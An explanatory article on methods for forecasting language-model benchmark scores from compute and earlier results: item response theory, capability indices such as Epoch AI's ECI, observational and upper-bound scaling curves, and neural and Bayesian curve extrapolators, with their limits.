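Versions of a model saved during training provide many more data points than a handful of finished models. McKenzie and colleagues tested saved versions of Anthropic's models from 33.6 million to 400 billion training tokens. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) also studies inverse scaling during pretraining, using ten of the contest's tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A decline in accuracy late in one model's training is a reason to test larger models before trusting an upward trend. It doesn't establish the scale at which larger models will decline, because longer training and a larger model can affect accuracy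 on a task differently.

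## What can replace a fixed curve fitted to raw accuracy?

Researchers have tried two replacements. One is to estimate an underlying ability from many questions or benchmarks, track how it grows, and convert it back into accuracy. The other is to train a neural network on many past curves, which avoids choosing a formula. Both approaches have beaten conventional fits in some tests. But both rely on data from existing models, so a change in training practice can make their predictions wrong, and neither is guaranteed to predict a kind of break that is missing from its data.

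### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly with probability

P(correct) = σ(θ − z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

When θ equals z, the probability is 50%. Suppose a benchmark has only two questions, with difficulties 0 and 6, and every tenfold increase in compute raises ability by 2.

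| Compute (FLOPs) | Ability θ | Easy question | Hard question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 10^21 | 2 | 88% | 2% | 45% |
| 10^22 | 4 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 10^23 | 6 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |
| 10^24 | 8 | almost 100% | 88% | 94% |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but accuracy gains 20 points, then 10, then 20, then 19. Accuracy rises more slowly where models have almost mastered the easy question but rarely solve the hard one. A curve fitted to accuracy would need breaks to describe this pattern, while ability plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line.

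An evaluator who knows how difficult each question is can estimate a model's ability from very few answers. If a model assigns a 12% probability to the correct answer to the hard question, its ability is about 4, and it should get the easy question right 98% of the time. The evaluator can also compare two models that answered different questions.

### A difficulty for every question

*Item Response Scaling Laws* applies this idea to 6,612 saved versions of the DataDecide models, which have between 4 million and one billion parameters and cover 25 mixtures of training text. It assumes that ability grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, and predicts accuracy by averaging σ(d·(θ − z)) over the questions. The extra constant d measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones.

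The researchers first estimated the constants of 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks, using the answers of models trained on five of the mixtures. For the other 20 mixtures, they used only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each to be as informative as possible about the model's ability. A question is most informative when its outcome is least certain. For a model with an ability of 4, the hard question in the example above is about six times as informative as the easy one.

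They then predicted which of two mixtures would produce the more accurate one-billion-parameter model. On MMLU and the two ARC benchmarks, the method did about as well as two-stage prediction using the probability of the correct option on every question. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attribute to questions that are too similar in difficulty.

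An ability estimate from easy questions can also help predict accuracy on hard ones. The researchers estimated ability from ARC-Easy alone and used it to predict the scaling curve on ARC-Challenge, with a close match in the example they show. But they already knew how difficult the ARC-Challenge questions were, because other models had answered them. So the method saves a lot of testing on established benchmarks, but it can't forecast scores on a new benchmark until some models have taken it.

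The formula also helps explain the power law for repeated attempts. In the two-question example, ten attempts raise the average for a model with an ability of 4 from 55% to 86%, almost entirely because its chance of solving the hard question rises from 12% to 72%. *Item Response Scaling Laws* cites work from 2025 showing that averaging over a benchmark can produce the power law if enough questions have very low success rates.

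### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A saturated benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing old and new benchmarks on the same scale. They treat each benchmark as if it were a single exam question:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale using models tested on both. Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks, and one model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. The new benchmark is then 3.6 units harder. If a later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 60%, it should score about 98% on the old one. The later model is 1.8 units more capable than the first, although their scores on the old benchmark would differ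 by only 8 percentage points.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Although the formula includes neither compute nor release dates, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the best score on a benchmark with an α of 4 goes from 10% to 90% in two years. This fits the research group Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

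Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 150 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

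Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark to turn an ECI value back into an expected score. The same ECI value can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on a set of mock AIME problems but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder math benchmark.

A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Forecasting coding scores from the overall index would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

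The scale is least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Perfect scores also cause a problem, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Replacing a perfect score with 99% puts the model 4.6/α units above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9% puts it 6.9/α units above. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), the result still depends on the value that replaces a perfect score.

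### When training practice changes

Capability is also easier than raw accuracy to relate to compute, as long as the training recipe stays the same. In three generations of Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability on average. But among the most capable models, better methods added about 0.3 units a year at the same compute, roughly the gain from a sixfold increase in compute. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Still, a curve of capability against compute fitted to last year's models will probably underestimate next year's.

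Extrapolating capability over time accounts for the usual rate of improvement in methods, but not for a sudden change in that rate. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as the worst case for the method, so the small error is encouraging. In 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 again scored higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

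### Predicting one benchmark from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* describes models by several abilities instead of one. It uses 77 public base models from 21 families, so the researchers did not have to train their own. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was close to a general average and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second put more weight on mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

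Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope and starting point differed between families. A formula in compute alone would therefore mix efficient and inefficient families. The study predicts a new task from the components instead:

accuracy = σ(w0 + w1·S1 + w2·S2 + w3·S3)

S1 to S3 are the model's values on the three components, and the weights are fitted separately for each task.

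To test this formula, the researchers fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tests included four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had called emergent. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the components predicted the stronger models much better than training compute did. In May 2024 the researchers also published their fitted formulas, which gave accurate predictions for models released over the following months, including the largest Llama 3.1 model.

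These forecasts need more information than a scaling law usually uses. To predict how Llama 3.1 would do on a task, the researchers used its scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. This method is useful for estimating performance on an expensive test, and it worked for GPT-4 on two benchmarks of AI agents. But a developer who hasn't yet trained the model has no such scores and would first have to extrapolate the components from compute within one model family, which adds another source of error.

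The method also assumes that the public scores accurately reflect ability. If a model has seen some of the test questions during training (contamination), its estimated ability is too high, and so are the forecasts for other tasks. For example, in the simple formula with α = 1, if contamination raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on the only benchmark used to estimate its ability, the forecast for another test rises from 20% to 36%. Using many benchmarks reduces the error, but only if most of them are free of contamination. The study leaves this problem for later work.

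### The best scores at a given compute

Two models trained with equal compute can perform very differently after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate the upper end of the range instead of the average. They collected about 5,000 results from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 models themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of pretraining compute, intended to lie above 98% of the models. To achieve this, the fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it.

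| Benchmark | Upper range at 10^24 FLOPs | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Less well in the earliest test |
| BBH (hard BIG-Bench tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 54% | No, newer models did better |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

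Only about one model in 50 should exceed these figures, so a developer should not expect to reach them in a single attempt. They are more useful for judging whether a target is realistic for a given budget.

To see whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three and tested it on models from the next. For the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. However, a share of 96% would mean that 4% of models beat the curve, twice as many as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that a curve can last for some months but don't show whether it extrapolates to larger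 models.

Mathematics is the clearest case of a curve going out of date. In a separate fit using model size and release date, the upper range for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOPs, and the table gives 54% for that budget. On MMLU-Pro, the upper range for models of this size rose only from 15% to 52%. Post-training seems to improve mathematical reasoning much more than it adds knowledge.

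The upper curve can also hide reversals. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models often scored lower than others trained with less compute, while the best scores after post-training rose steadily. If one large model does badly but another at the same compute does well, the upper curve doesn't fall, so it can't guarantee that a particular developer's next model will improve.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination by comparing 90 models on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and the newer AIME 2025. If models released after AIME 2025 had been trained on its questions, they should do better on it than expected from their MATH-500 scores. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The test can't rule out a modest effect, and it could miss contamination that raised scores on both benchmarks.

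### A network trained on past curves

The second approach replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is by a team that includes all three researchers who had classified only 39% of downstream curves as predictable. It trains a network called NeuNeu to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. The network's inputs are a model's accuracy so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of text. The individual probabilities keep information that an average loss leaves out, such as whether a model is moderately good at every token or excellent at some and poor at others.

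NeuNeu's training data came from 144 public runs of models with 90 million to one billion parameters. Each run was tested on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves. NeuNeu uses the first 20% of a new run to predict the rest. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from average loss. The next table gives the errors on some of the tasks and includes results for a broken neural scaling law (BNSL) and a version of NeuNeu that uses only past accuracy.

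| Task | Logistic curve | BNSL | Past accuracy only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 points | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Hu and colleagues gave the older formulas the true future loss, which helped them in the comparison. But the formulas were at a disadvantage because they had to use the same curve for every run on a given task, while NeuNeu was given the start of the run it was predicting. About 90% of the improvement remained when the network was given only past accuracy. Much of its advantage may therefore come from using the run's own history, and a conventional curve adjusted to that history would have been a stronger baseline. The BNSL also had loss as its input here, so these results don't show how well it extrapolates from model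 size or compute.

NeuNeu performed well on unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model that was not a pure transformer. The logistic curve and the BNSL had errors about four times as high on these models as on new runs of familiar models, and NeuNeu outperformed them by its widest margin here. It also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, for which a conventional formula would need a new fit.

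The forecasts are most useful for deciding whether to continue a run. Given the first 20% of two runs, NeuNeu picked the one that would finish with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. But it doesn't predict how well a larger model will do before training starts, which is what scaling laws are usually used for. For a run that costs $100 million, the forecast arrives after about $20 million has been spent.

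NeuNeu also predicts a range of accuracies. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the measured accuracies, so its uncertainty estimates were nearly right on average. That average covers runs and tasks similar to existing ones, and it doesn't show how reliable the intervals would be after a large change in training practice.

### A range of possible curves

A fitted formula normally gives a single forecast, even when several different forecasts would fit the data. Suppose 1,000 plausible curves fit the measurements so far, and 700 of them level off at an error of 30% while 300 fall to 10%. The average forecast is 24%, which hardly any of the curves predict. A developer would learn more from seeing both outcomes and their probabilities.

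Bayesian extrapolation predicts a range of possible values. It starts with a prior, which describes the curves considered plausible before any measurements, and gives more weight to those that match the data. Calculating this directly is slow for complicated curves. Lee and colleagues instead trained a transformer on 1.6 million synthetic curves to predict the probabilities of later values from the beginning of each curve. This prior-fitted network forecasts a real curve in a single pass, and nobody has to choose the number of breaks.

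Some of the synthetic curves fall in a single segment, some fall in two to four segments joined by breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent. The falling segments use the formulas M3 and M4. The table compares the network's extrapolation errors (RMSLE) with those of M4 and BNSL, as fitted by Lee and colleagues.

| Curves | M4 | BNSL | Prior-fitted network |
|---|---|---|---|
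| 72 image classification tasks | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| 44 language curves | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0194 |
| 192 training curves of large language models | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
| 16 double descent curves | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |

On the image tasks, using the more accurate 2022 fit of BNSL reduces the network's advantage from 31% to 11%. That fit beat the network on ImageNet, Birds 200 and CIFAR-100, so the network's lead comes entirely from Caltech101, where BNSL failed badly. This suggests the network's main strength is avoiding large mistakes on noisy curves. BNSL also did better than the network on machine translation, with an error of 0.0184 against 0.0248, and on BIG-Bench, with 0.0164 against 0.0202.

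The choice of synthetic curves explains part of this pattern. Leaving out the ones that rise, which prepare the network for reversals, increased the error on double descent from 0.033 to 0.051 but reduced it on the language curves from 0.019 to 0.015. Lee and colleagues also adjusted the synthetic curves by eye until they resembled real ones from several fields. The network therefore still relies on assumptions, and it may be less accurate on curves from a field that nobody considered when designing the synthetic ones.

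When measurements of a double descent curve end while the error is rising, BNSL extends the rise indefinitely. The network instead predicts that the error will eventually fall, because every rise in the synthetic data drawn from its prior is followed by a fall. That assumption is sensible for double descent but could be badly wrong for inverse scaling, which may not reverse.

When the measurements end before the rise begins, the network fails to predict it. Lee and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately. If a synthetic curve was falling at the last point given to the network, they never included a later break. They reasoned that such a break is too hard to predict, since almost anything could happen, and that including it would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. The network's forecast range for a falling curve therefore assumes that no new break will occur. Like the BNSL,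 the network does not predict a distant sharp break, and a narrow range could make the forecast look safer than it is.
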